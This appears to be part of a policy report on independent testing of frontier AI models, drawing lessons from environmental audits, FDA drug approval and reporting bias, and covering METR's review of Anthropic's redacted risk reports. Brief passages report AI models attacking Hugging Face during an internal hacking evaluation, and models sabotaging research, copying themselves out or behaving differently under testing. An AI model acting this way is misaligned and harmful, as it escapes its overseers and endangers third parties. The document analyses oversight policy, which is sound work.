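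Dependence on access may be the hardest problem, because it affects even testers who take no money. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and accepts no funding for other assessments. It never accepts payment that depends on its results, and it discloses its funding in every public report. These are good rules, but SecureBio still needs developers to let it test their next models. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence can pressure testers to soften their findings.

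### Which remedies would suit AI?

Testers have started to write their own rules. METR, SecureBio and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, payment under AEF-1 should not depend on the results, testers should be free to choose their methods, and they must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer.

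This is a useful minimum, but disclosure alone would not have helped much in Gujarat, where everyone already knew that the factories paid the auditors. A fixed fee does not solve the problem either, because the client can still hire someone else next time. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and go further than AEF-1's rule on payment. The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the details for later:

| Remedy | Brundage and colleagues | IVOs under the FRONTIER Act, July text |
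|---|---|---|
| Regulator assigns the tester | See danger in letting companies choose, but do not settle on an alternative | No, the developer chooses a licensed IVO |
| Pooled payment | Want alternatives to direct payment, without choosing one | No, the developer hires the IVO |
| Random re-checks | Want an oversight body to examine the quality of audits | Left to the Under Secretary |
| Limit on income from one client | Yes, percentage undecided | Left to the Under Secretary |
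| Cooling-off period between jobs | Yes, with some flexibility | Left to the Under Secretary |
| Ban on consulting for audit clients | Want strict separation of the two kinds of work | Left to the Under Secretary |

The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The reports could expose a problem, but Congress or the Under Secretary would still have to fix it.

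**Assignment** would stop developers from shopping for a lenient tester. A regulator could pick at random only among testers qualified in the relevant field, because a virology group cannot do a hacking group's job. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn how a client works, but Mählmann's findings are a reason not to let them last indefinitely. A fixed term of about three years might be a fair compromise, provided the regulator also chose the successor. Under Gujarat's old three-year limit, the factory chose the next auditor, and false reports continued.

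**Pooled payment** has some support in the field. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. No single developer could then cut off a tester's income, but a tester that embarrassed the whole industry might still suffer if the companies controlled the fund. A regulator or independent trustees should therefore decide who gets the money. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards new payment models by the end of 2026. Under the White House accord, companies also have until the end of 2026 to hire their own auditors.

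**Random re-checks** would be affordable. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so repeating one audit in five from scratch would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 per audit. Re-checking a model is in one way easier than re-checking a factory, because a developer can save the exact version that the first team tested, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

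Accuracy bonuses would be harder to copy in AI testing. In Gujarat, both teams measured the same chemicals with the same methods, but two honest AI testers can reach different results because one is better at drawing out a model's abilities. A regulator might instead plant a hidden flaw in a model and see which testers reported it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper in which an employer similarly makes a secret change and checks whether the inspector notices.

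**Limits on income and cooling-off periods** need some flexibility while the field is small. A strict income limit could force good testers with only a few clients to close. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently left a developer could do narrow technical jobs on an audit but not lead it. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose any shares they hold.

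A ban on testers consulting for the companies they test could start immediately. A firm that helped design a developer's safeguards should not later certify them. Specialists could still do both consulting and certification, as long as they did them for different companies.

A law that adopted all of these remedies would still need to guarantee testers access to the models. About 30% of the factories in the Gujarat experiment filed no audit in the first year, although they could be shut down for it. Some said the rules did not apply to them, and others had closed or took the risk. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a developer refuses access without a good reason. That would make it riskier for a developer to shut out a tester that had criticised its last model.

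## What does drug approval show about testing before sale?

Drug companies also pay for the tests on their own products, and usually run them. But the FDA has a say in how the tests are run, and can inspect the results and forbid the company to sell the drug. The White House adviser Kevin Hassett had this system in mind in May 2026 when he compared risky AI models with new medicines. The system has existed in roughly its present form since 1962, long enough for researchers to study both the harm it prevents and the harm it causes.

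### How a new drug reaches the market

The company developing a drug, known as the sponsor, first tests it on cells and animals in the laboratory. Before testing the drug on people, the sponsor must send the FDA the results and a detailed plan for the human trials. The FDA can demand changes to the plan and can stop a trial at any point if the drug looks unsafe or ineffective.

Human trials normally have three phases. The descriptions below follow *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*, a medical review. The success rates, for 2014 to 2023, come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

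| Stage | Who takes part | Main question | Share of drugs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | A few people, usually healthy | What dose is safe? | 47% |
| Phase II | A small group of patients | Does it seem to work, and at what dose? | 28% |
| Phase III | Larger groups of patients | Does it work at that dose, and what harm does it do? | 55% |
| FDA review | No new patients | Do the data justify approval? | 92% |

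A phase III trial usually has a control group that gets a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers assign patients to groups at random, so a large difference in the results is probably due to the drug. The sponsor pays for the trial but has limited freedom to choose a design that favours its product. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, companies test under a protocol agreed with the agency.

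The sponsor then applies for approval, and FDA staff review its data, generally without repeating the trials. The law requires evidence of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which in practice leaves room for judgement. A statistician who advised the FDA told Seidman that no trial he examined would pass if the agency applied the highest standards, as Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 study of the dispute over drug regulation.

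The final review removes few drugs. At Norstella's rates, about 928 of every 1,000 drugs that enter phase I drop out before the sponsor applies for approval, and only about six fail afterwards. Sponsors abandon some drugs for commercial reasons, but they also know what evidence the FDA will want, so its standard influences their decisions years before they apply.

Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. By the 3/n rule, an injury that none of 3,000 trial patients suffered could still affect about one user in 1,000. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports of harm after a drug goes on sale, and can require new warnings or seek a recall.

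### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 an American company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a syrup. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had not tested the syrup for safety, and no law required it to until Congress passed one the next year.

Under the 1938 law, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within the time limit, normally 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. The FDA could not demand proof that the drug worked, and nobody supervised the tests on people.

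Thalidomide exposed that last gap. Women in Europe and elsewhere who took this sedative early in pregnancy gave birth to thousands of children with malformed limbs. In the United States, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, blocked the application because she thought the testing was inadequate. But the 1938 law allowed companies to give unapproved drugs to doctors for research. Seidman reports that doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, 624 of whom were reported as pregnant. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets in early pregnancy.

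Congress responded with the 1962 drug amendments, which gave the FDA control over human trials, required proof that a drug worked and ended automatic approval. The requirement for proof of effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating expensive drugs of doubtful value since 1959, and the scandal helped him get his bill passed.

Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* points out that the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when news of the harm arrived, and might otherwise have approved it. It quotes two drug researchers who thought even the 1962 rules would not have kept the drug off the market. They may be right, because rats and mice are fairly resistant to thalidomide, so animal tests could have missed the danger. Kelsey's delay protected Americans largely because people in other countries were already taking the drug. A pause before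 an AI release will do less good if nobody learns anything about the model during it.

### Did the 1962 law cost patients good drugs?

A regulator can also harm patients by keeping a good drug from them. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this harm in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). An average of 41.5 drugs with a new chemical formula reached the American market each year from 1951 to 1962, compared with 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

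To estimate how much of the fall the amendments caused, Peltzman modelled how many new drugs companies would want to sell, based on the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the amendments, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments. A worldwide shortage of ideas is an unlikely explanation, because the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71.

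The decline could still have been good for patients if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would have stopped prescribing useless drugs as they gained experience, but demand for the drugs introduced before 1962 held up well over four years. He estimated that consumers were losing $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits the missing drugs would have provided, and another $50 million from weaker price competition. They saved at most $100 million to $150 million on ineffective drugs, and probably less than half that. He estimated the net loss as equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

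The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had begun before the law. Peltzman's model accounts for that earlier fall, but it was fitted to only 15 years of data, so it is weak evidence that the law caused all of the later decline. The FDA also argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady. Peltzman answered that the agency's definition of "important" was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the agency's list did show a significant change.

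A more serious weakness is that his measure of benefit depends on what doctors prescribed, and the senators objected that doctors often prescribe badly. Some of Peltzman's own figures also suggest that the law improved the quality of new drugs. In evaluations by the American Medical Association, 10% of the drugs from 1960–62 fell into his category for ineffective or unproven drugs, compared with 2% of those from 1964–70, though the overall difference in ratings fell just short of statistical significance. His article also leaves out safety, which he treated in a separate study that Seidman calls highly speculative.

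The pharmacologist William Wardell made a case that the FDA found harder to dismiss. He compared specific drugs available in Britain and the United States and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from their stricter rules. Two of the drugs Americans lacked, practolol and oxprenolol, could help some heart patients who could not tolerate the American alternative. In 1974 a senior FDA official retracted the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing of value. But supporters of the stricter rules could also cite practolol, because it later turned out to cause serious eye damage and its maker withdrew the tablets from general use in the mid-1970s.

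The 1962 law probably reduced the number of new drugs, at least for a time. The FDA now approves more, with 46 in 2025 and about 50 a year from 2018 to 2024, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*. These totals include biological medicines, so they are not strictly comparable with Peltzman's. They show that a strict approval system can coexist with a productive industry, but nobody knows how many drugs a looser system would have produced.

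Estimates of the cost of developing a new drug vary widely. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, another version of the Cato article, extrapolates from past growth in costs to reach at least $8 billion. Studies that start from trial data give much lower figures. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, put the median at $708 million for 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. The mean was $1.31 billion because a few drugs cost far more than the rest. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, calculated a mean of $879.3 million.

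Most of this money goes on failed drugs and the cost of tying up capital for years. Mulcahy and colleagues' median falls to $150 million when they count only direct spending on the successful drug. Even that includes early research that a company would need to do without any regulator. So approval rules account for only part of the cost, though a large part of the time. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that total development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, because both the trials and the gaps between them got longer.

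### Do deadlines make the FDA careless?

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return aims to decide on applications by set deadlines. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

The FDA found mistakes in the study's data, and Carpenter published a correction. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 were later flagged for severe safety problems. Carpenter said that his conclusions still held and that the FDA's own records contained errors. Such errors matter with numbers this small. Fifteen per cent of 88 is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying five drugs would move the rate to about 9%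 or 20%.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more detailed data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They found that decisions cluster just before deadlines, and they again linked time pressure to safety problems after approval. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed their analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Risky drugs might also end up near the deadline even if reviewers never rushed, because drugs with ambiguous safety data take longer to review.

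There is stronger evidence that deadlines change when officials decide than that deadlines make their decisions worse. The effect on timing is still a reason to be careful with the deadlines in AI proposals, because an agency with 30 days to examine a model will probably make many of its decisions in the last few days, when it has little time to follow up a strange result.

### The case for an "FDA for AI"

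The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and compared AI models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It judged that the models were at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous. It recommended that a regulator approve the most capable models before release, and also approve some high-risk applications built on them. Developers would have to show that their models were safe, outsiders would audit them, and the regulator would have wide powers to demand information.

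*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) comes from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the big technology companies. It takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency and calls an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor", but it makes a strong argument for approval before sale. Rich companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business, whereas a company that cannot sell its product without approval has a powerful incentive to cooperate. The FDA's influence drops sharply once the product is on the market.

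AI Now also values the knowledge that the FDA's rules produce. Companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked until they needed evidence to sell them. A similar rule might make AI developers investigate behaviour that they now only observe. The group also wants developers to prove that their products have benefits, because a regulator can't weigh risks against benefits if nobody has measured the benefits.

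Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA as well as the deadline studies, examined the idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which the government requires certain experiments and grants or refuses a licence at least partly on the results. They warn that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, nobody can list all the possible harms, risks can spread from one system or user to others, and many companies may be involved in building and using one model. They think better testing and experience with lighter rules could overcome some of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024), which draws on their work, also supports seriously considering approval regulation but calls for much of the groundwork to be done first.

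### The case against copying the FDA

Opponents argue first that regulators have more reason to avoid approving a bad product than to avoid delaying a good one. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings. If it delays a good one, most of the people who would have benefited never find out. Seidman quotes an FDA commissioner of the 1970s who could not find any congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug. An AI regulator would face the same imbalance. The public would hear about an attack that used an approved model, but nobody could identify a hospital that was harmed because a delayed model wasn't available to find a flaw in its software.

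One official can also delay approvals, even when the law is sound. The FDA approved no new heart drugs from 1968 to 1972, and its staff told Seidman that one official had been able to block them. He distrusted the drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs. With only a few experts qualified to judge frontier models, one unusually cautious tester could have as much power.

Approval also favours large companies. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that regulation was a major cause of higher costs and risks in drug development, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms. Mulcahy and colleagues found that trials at firms outside the top 20 had research costs about 38% higher per patient-month. Some of that gap may reflect different kinds of research, but a small AI developer has good reason to expect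 the same disadvantage.

Some critics think the FDA does more harm than good. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) cites Peltzman's findings and a 1981 study by the economist Steven Wiggins, who also concluded that regulation had raised costs and reduced the number of new drugs. These critics often point to "off-label" prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved. Doctors routinely do this based on journals and experience, and the critics see this as evidence that doctors can judge effectiveness without a government veto.

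The economist Gary Becker wanted to relax the requirement to prove that drugs are effective and give patients more information instead. In a passage reproduced in *Quotations*, a collection of economists' views on the FDA, he suggested labels that distinguish claims backed by clinical evidence from those that are not. A similar rule for AI might require developers to publish test results and let customers decide.

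Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, call licensing and related proposals a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". They fear that America would lose its lead in computing. In one respect their worry applies more to AI than to drugs, because a foreign company needs FDA approval to sell medicine in American pharmacies, while a foreign developer can put a model on the internet for anyone to download.

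### How well the comparison holds

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, which largely determine what the trials must measure. Frontier models have no such list of uses, so AI Now thinks FDA-style rules fit individual applications better than the underlying models. That is surely right for products like medical chatbots, which the FDA is already considering how to test. But approving individual applications would miss misuse such as building a biological weapon, because nobody would seek approval for it. A regulator has to test the model itself for dangers of that kind, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes.

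A model's benefits are harder to measure than a drug's. The FDA can accept severe side effects from a cancer drug if a trial shows that patients live longer. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would similarly weigh a model's expected benefits against catastrophic risk. No trial can measure the total benefit of a general-purpose model, so the verifiers would have to rely on rough estimates, many of them from the developer.

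A pill also contains the same molecule years after its approval, whereas GPT-6 Astra had a successor within 11 weeks. Developers can also change a model after release, so an AI approval would need to specify the version, tools and safeguards it covers. Approval would have to be much faster than the FDA's. According to an older Cato Institute analysis, drug development took most of a decade by 1976, up from a couple of years in the early 1960s. At that speed, AI models would be long outdated by the time they were approved.

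When a drug causes harm, it mostly harms the people who take it, though there are exceptions such as thalidomide, which harmed their children. This makes Becker's proposal plausible for drugs, because an informed adult can accept a risk for the sake of a possible cure. The proposal does not work for an engineered epidemic, because the victims never agreed to the risk. The case for a government veto is therefore stronger for catastrophic AI risks than for many medicines. Becker's approach may be enough for risks that fall mainly on the customer, such as bad code written by a model.

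Testing is the weakest part of the comparison. Before 1962, much of the evidence that drug companies sent to the FDA was testimonials, and supporters of AI regulation can reasonably hope that a legal requirement would improve AI tests too. But researchers had shown how to run a randomised drug trial by the late 1940s, so Congress was spreading a method that already worked. AI testers are still looking for such a method in areas such as loss of control. Unlike a molecule, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

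Some AI mistakes are harder to correct than a bad drug approval because people can copy a model after its release. The FDA can get a drug off pharmacy shelves, and a competitor generally needs the agency's permission to sell a copy. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers even faster, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a regulator would have the best reason to copy the FDA's caution with open-weight models.

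### What an AI regulator could borrow

Agreeing on a protocol before testing begins, as in drug approval, should transfer well to AI testing. The regulator would also need access to all the data, including data from abandoned tests, because unpublished drug trials have shown how misleading a selection of good results can be.

The burden of proof needs more adjustment for AI models, because a trial that finds no effect counts against a drug, while a test that finds no dangerous abilities counts in favour of a model. A regulator could narrow this difference by asking developers to prove a positive claim, such as that their safeguards stop skilled attackers. It could also borrow the control group from drug trials. To learn whether a model helps beginners with dangerous biology, testers can give some of them the model and others only a search engine, and have both groups attempt a harmless task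 that needs similar skills.

Until 1962, Congress let a new drug count as approved if the regulator did not respond in time. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would apply a similar rule to AI when the government missed a deadline. The deadline studies give some reason to avoid a rigid limit, but the history of the heart drugs is a reason to have a limit of some kind. Together they support Khan's idea of a time-limited extension, though the agency should have to give its reasons in writing and no single official should be able to renew the extension indefinitely.

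An AI regulator should also record the mistakes that nobody complains about. Congress could ask the Government Accountability Office to look for models that testers delayed without good reason, and for customers who went without them.

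## Should test results be published?

An AI regulator with the FDA's powers could see all of a developer's results, including the bad ones. Deciding who else should see them is harder. Customers and outside researchers have good reasons to want a model's test results, but the full record of a biology test might help a terrorist, and that of a developer's research would help its competitors.

Publication does not have to be all or nothing. A developer can disclose that it ran a test, how it ran it, what the model scored, the raw evidence (such as transcripts of the model's work) or the questions themselves. It can also tell some people more than others. This table shows one reasonable way to do it:

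| | Regulator | Auditor | Customers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Method | In full | In full | Enough to judge whether the test fits their use | Yes, without details that would help an attacker |
| Score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a delay if it points to an unfixed weakness |
| Raw evidence | In full | In full | Records that bear on their use, in confidence | Selected examples |
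| Questions | In full | If needed to check the test | After retirement | After retirement, unless they would help an attacker |

A bank that plans to let a model read its email needs more detailed test results than a headline score, and it can ask for them in its contract. Members of the public have no such contract, so they see only the results that the law requires the developer to disclose or that the developer chooses to share.

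### What drug companies left out of the journals

The best evidence for publishing test results comes from antidepressants. Drug companies had to tell the FDA about all their trials, whether or not they later published them. In *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues listed 74 trials registered with the FDA, covering 12 drugs and 12,564 patients, and looked for each one in the medical journals.

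The results below come from *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of many such cases:

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the published literature, 94% of the trials appeared to have positive results, compared with 51% in the FDA's analysis. The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective than the FDA's data did. The FDA had approved all 12 drugs, so the published results overstated real benefits.

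Journal articles can exaggerate a drug's effect even when no trials are missing. Every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) in the FDA's files had reached a journal, but the drug's effect was still 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. Some journal articles reported only selected analyses. Leaving out patients who quit a trial can make a drug look better, since some of them quit because the drug was not working or made them ill.

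Summaries can hide harm too. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes antidepressant trials that recorded suicidal thoughts and behaviour under labels such as "emotional lability". Only someone with the underlying records could notice this. AI testers also have to decide how to label what a model did, so auditors should be able to read the transcripts.

The pattern is not limited to antidepressants. *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* (Rising, Bacchetti and Bero, 2008) examined the trials behind new drugs approved in 2001 and 2002, and found that trials with favourable results were more likely to be published in a journal.

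The FDA knew about the disappointing trials, but doctors were choosing treatments based on what they read in journals. Even when Kirsch and colleagues (2008) asked the agency for its data on six antidepressants for *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, the release left out the average results of nine trials that had failed to show a significant benefit. If only the regulator saw the test results for AI models, a hospital choosing one would be in much the same position as those doctors.

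### Registering tests in advance

The main remedy in medicine is to register a trial before it begins. The entry names the trial's main outcome, so anyone can later see if the trial went unreported or if its sponsor switched to a more flattering measure. The American public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and from 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish new trials that sponsors had not registered before enrolling patients. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for most drug trials after phase I and required many sponsors to post their results, usually within a year of finishing.

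Sponsors of clinical trials have often missed the legal deadline for posting results. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in the *Lancet* that sponsors had posted results for 64% of the 4,209 trials whose results were due, and for only 41% on time. Companies complied more often than universities. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not yet imposed any.

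Reporting has still improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, found less reporting bias in trials of newer antidepressants than in trials of older ones. Journals reported nearly half of the newer drugs' disappointing results as disappointing, compared with about a tenth for the older drugs. Trial registration probably contributed, although companies and journals changed other policies over the same period.

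AI developers could register tests in the same way, by filing the model version, the method and the warning threshold before they start. The public could then see that a test existed even if its result had to stay secret. Developers run many informal tests during training, and listing them all would be pointless, so any duty to register should cover only the tests that support a release decision. A developer might still try tests privately first and register only those it expected to go well. To prevent this, the regulator would have to name some tests that every developer must run.

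### How well do AI developers report?

Several developers released important models in 2025 without a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. No American law required these reports at the time, though California's SB 53 now requires them from large developers.

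The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the criteria and the companies covered, so the fall may overstate how much disclosure declined, but 40 is still a poor score.

A report published on time can still leave out what an expert needs to judge the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to explain which threat a test concerns, how they built and scored it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities and how well people do on the same task. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

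These details can change how a reader interprets a result, as OpenAI's scoring of refusals did for GPT-6 Astra. But a STREAM score measures only how clearly a developer has described its tests, so it can be high even if the tests are weak or the model is dangerous.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked. All three were weak on examples of test material and on the exact conditions under which testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Readers who don't know those conditions can't tell how much a low score means.

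### METR and Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic publishes long risk reports, and METR reviews parts of them. In May 2026, METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. The argument relied on a survey of 16 employees, which METR thought gave little evidence about the overall risk. It also relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, as METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

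The August report disclosed more. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* was impressed by how much this one revealed that Anthropic could have kept to itself. Anthropic disclosed, for instance, that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months in contractors' chats, which a test of the finished product could easily have missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious thing in the document.

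Anthropic's public report sounded more certain about how much AI had sped up its research than the private version that METR read. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

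The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

METR published a larger study the same day. Its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

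The public can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to the assessment, the company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

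Much of the remaining evidence comes from benchmarks, which leave considerable uncertainty. METR's main estimate from Anthropic's capability index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also had other evidence, but readers can't check what it showed.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in late November. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent the company from sharing it privately with Parliament. In *AI R&D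 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) backed a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company.

### What an auditor can say about missing evidence

METR's agreement with Anthropic also gave it the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without the table, readers might have assumed that the benchmarks were the only evidence.

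Statements about whether redactions affected a report's conclusions are useful because redactions vary so much in importance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, says that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the text noted it. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed the redactions, which included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none had affected the conclusions. The November study was much harder for outsiders to check.

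An auditor can also judge whether the redactions were reasonable. In its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR read the unredacted text and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. But an auditor can do this only if the developer shows it the unredacted text and lets it comment, and a law could require developers to do both.

### When secrecy is justified

Publishing some results would help people do harm. SecureBio could safely report that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help evade DNA screening, but publishing the model's full answers would be reckless. Releasing the score without the transcripts solves most of this problem, but outside virologists then can't judge whether the questions cover the steps that real attackers find difficult. A regulator could let a few vetted scientists read the questions and publish their opinion of them.

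Testers often need to keep a security weakness secret only until the developer fixes it. Software companies and researchers commonly agree on a publication date, which gives the company time to act but stops it from burying the problem. AI testers and developers could do the same. A fixed date works badly if nobody knows how to fix the weakness, or if people have already downloaded the model. In those cases, the regulator would have to decide whether a public warning would help defenders more than attackers.

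Sharing secrets with outsiders also creates more places they can be stolen from. METR reported two notable security incidents in 2026, though it believes nobody accessed sensitive information. Regulators and auditors should therefore be able to inspect the most sensitive records on the developer's premises, without taking copies.

Publication can also spoil a test. A regulator can keep questions secret until it replaces them, but tests of conduct are harder to protect. Even if testers delay publishing the transcripts and write new scenarios, a description of the general method might help a model recognize the next version. An auditor who has seen the whole test can at least tell the public whether the published summary is fair.

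Trade secrets are the hardest case. Anthropic says its redactions are partly for safety, because it wants the industry to slow down and publishing its research methods could speed up its rivals. The redactions also protect its lead. Outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more for a particular passage, and Byrne wrote that the company's reasoning added to concerns that developers put competition before public safety.

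It would help to disclose the evidence in stages, to the regulator at once and to the public when it is no longer commercially valuable. The regulator, rather than the company, should decide what to redact, after hearing the company's reasons. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic proposes a less demanding arrangement, in which outside evaluators get deep access and share their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic's dealings with METR show how little of the evidence may reach the public if the company has the final say.

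Neither arrangement fully answers Byrne's concern. If AI progress has doubled in speed, legislators need to know now, and evidence released a year later may come too late. They could send an expert adviser to read the full report in confidence, as long as the adviser could say publicly whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions.

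## Is release the right moment to test, and what should follow a failure?

Test results are of little use if a model causes harm before they are available. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure those skills in full, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A compulsory test before public release would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during internal testing.

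### What a check at release can miss

Testing before sale makes sense for a car or a toy, which mainly endangers the people who use it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a powerful model can endanger the public even before the company releases it. Thieves can steal its files, employees can misuse it, and the model might pursue goals that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

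Laws written around release deal poorly with these dangers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares American and European rules and proposals from 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would ban developers from deploying an advanced model without taking part in federal tests, but it defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer that kept its model in-house would still have to hand over code and model files on request, but officials can only request files for models they know about.

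California and New York cover internal use. Large developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. In the EU, the detailed report is due when the developer puts the model on the market. If a model never leaves the company, officials mostly get a general description of the company's procedures. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public release, so regulators may be able to apply some existing rules to internal use, though a clear definition would avoid a lawsuit over the word's meaning.

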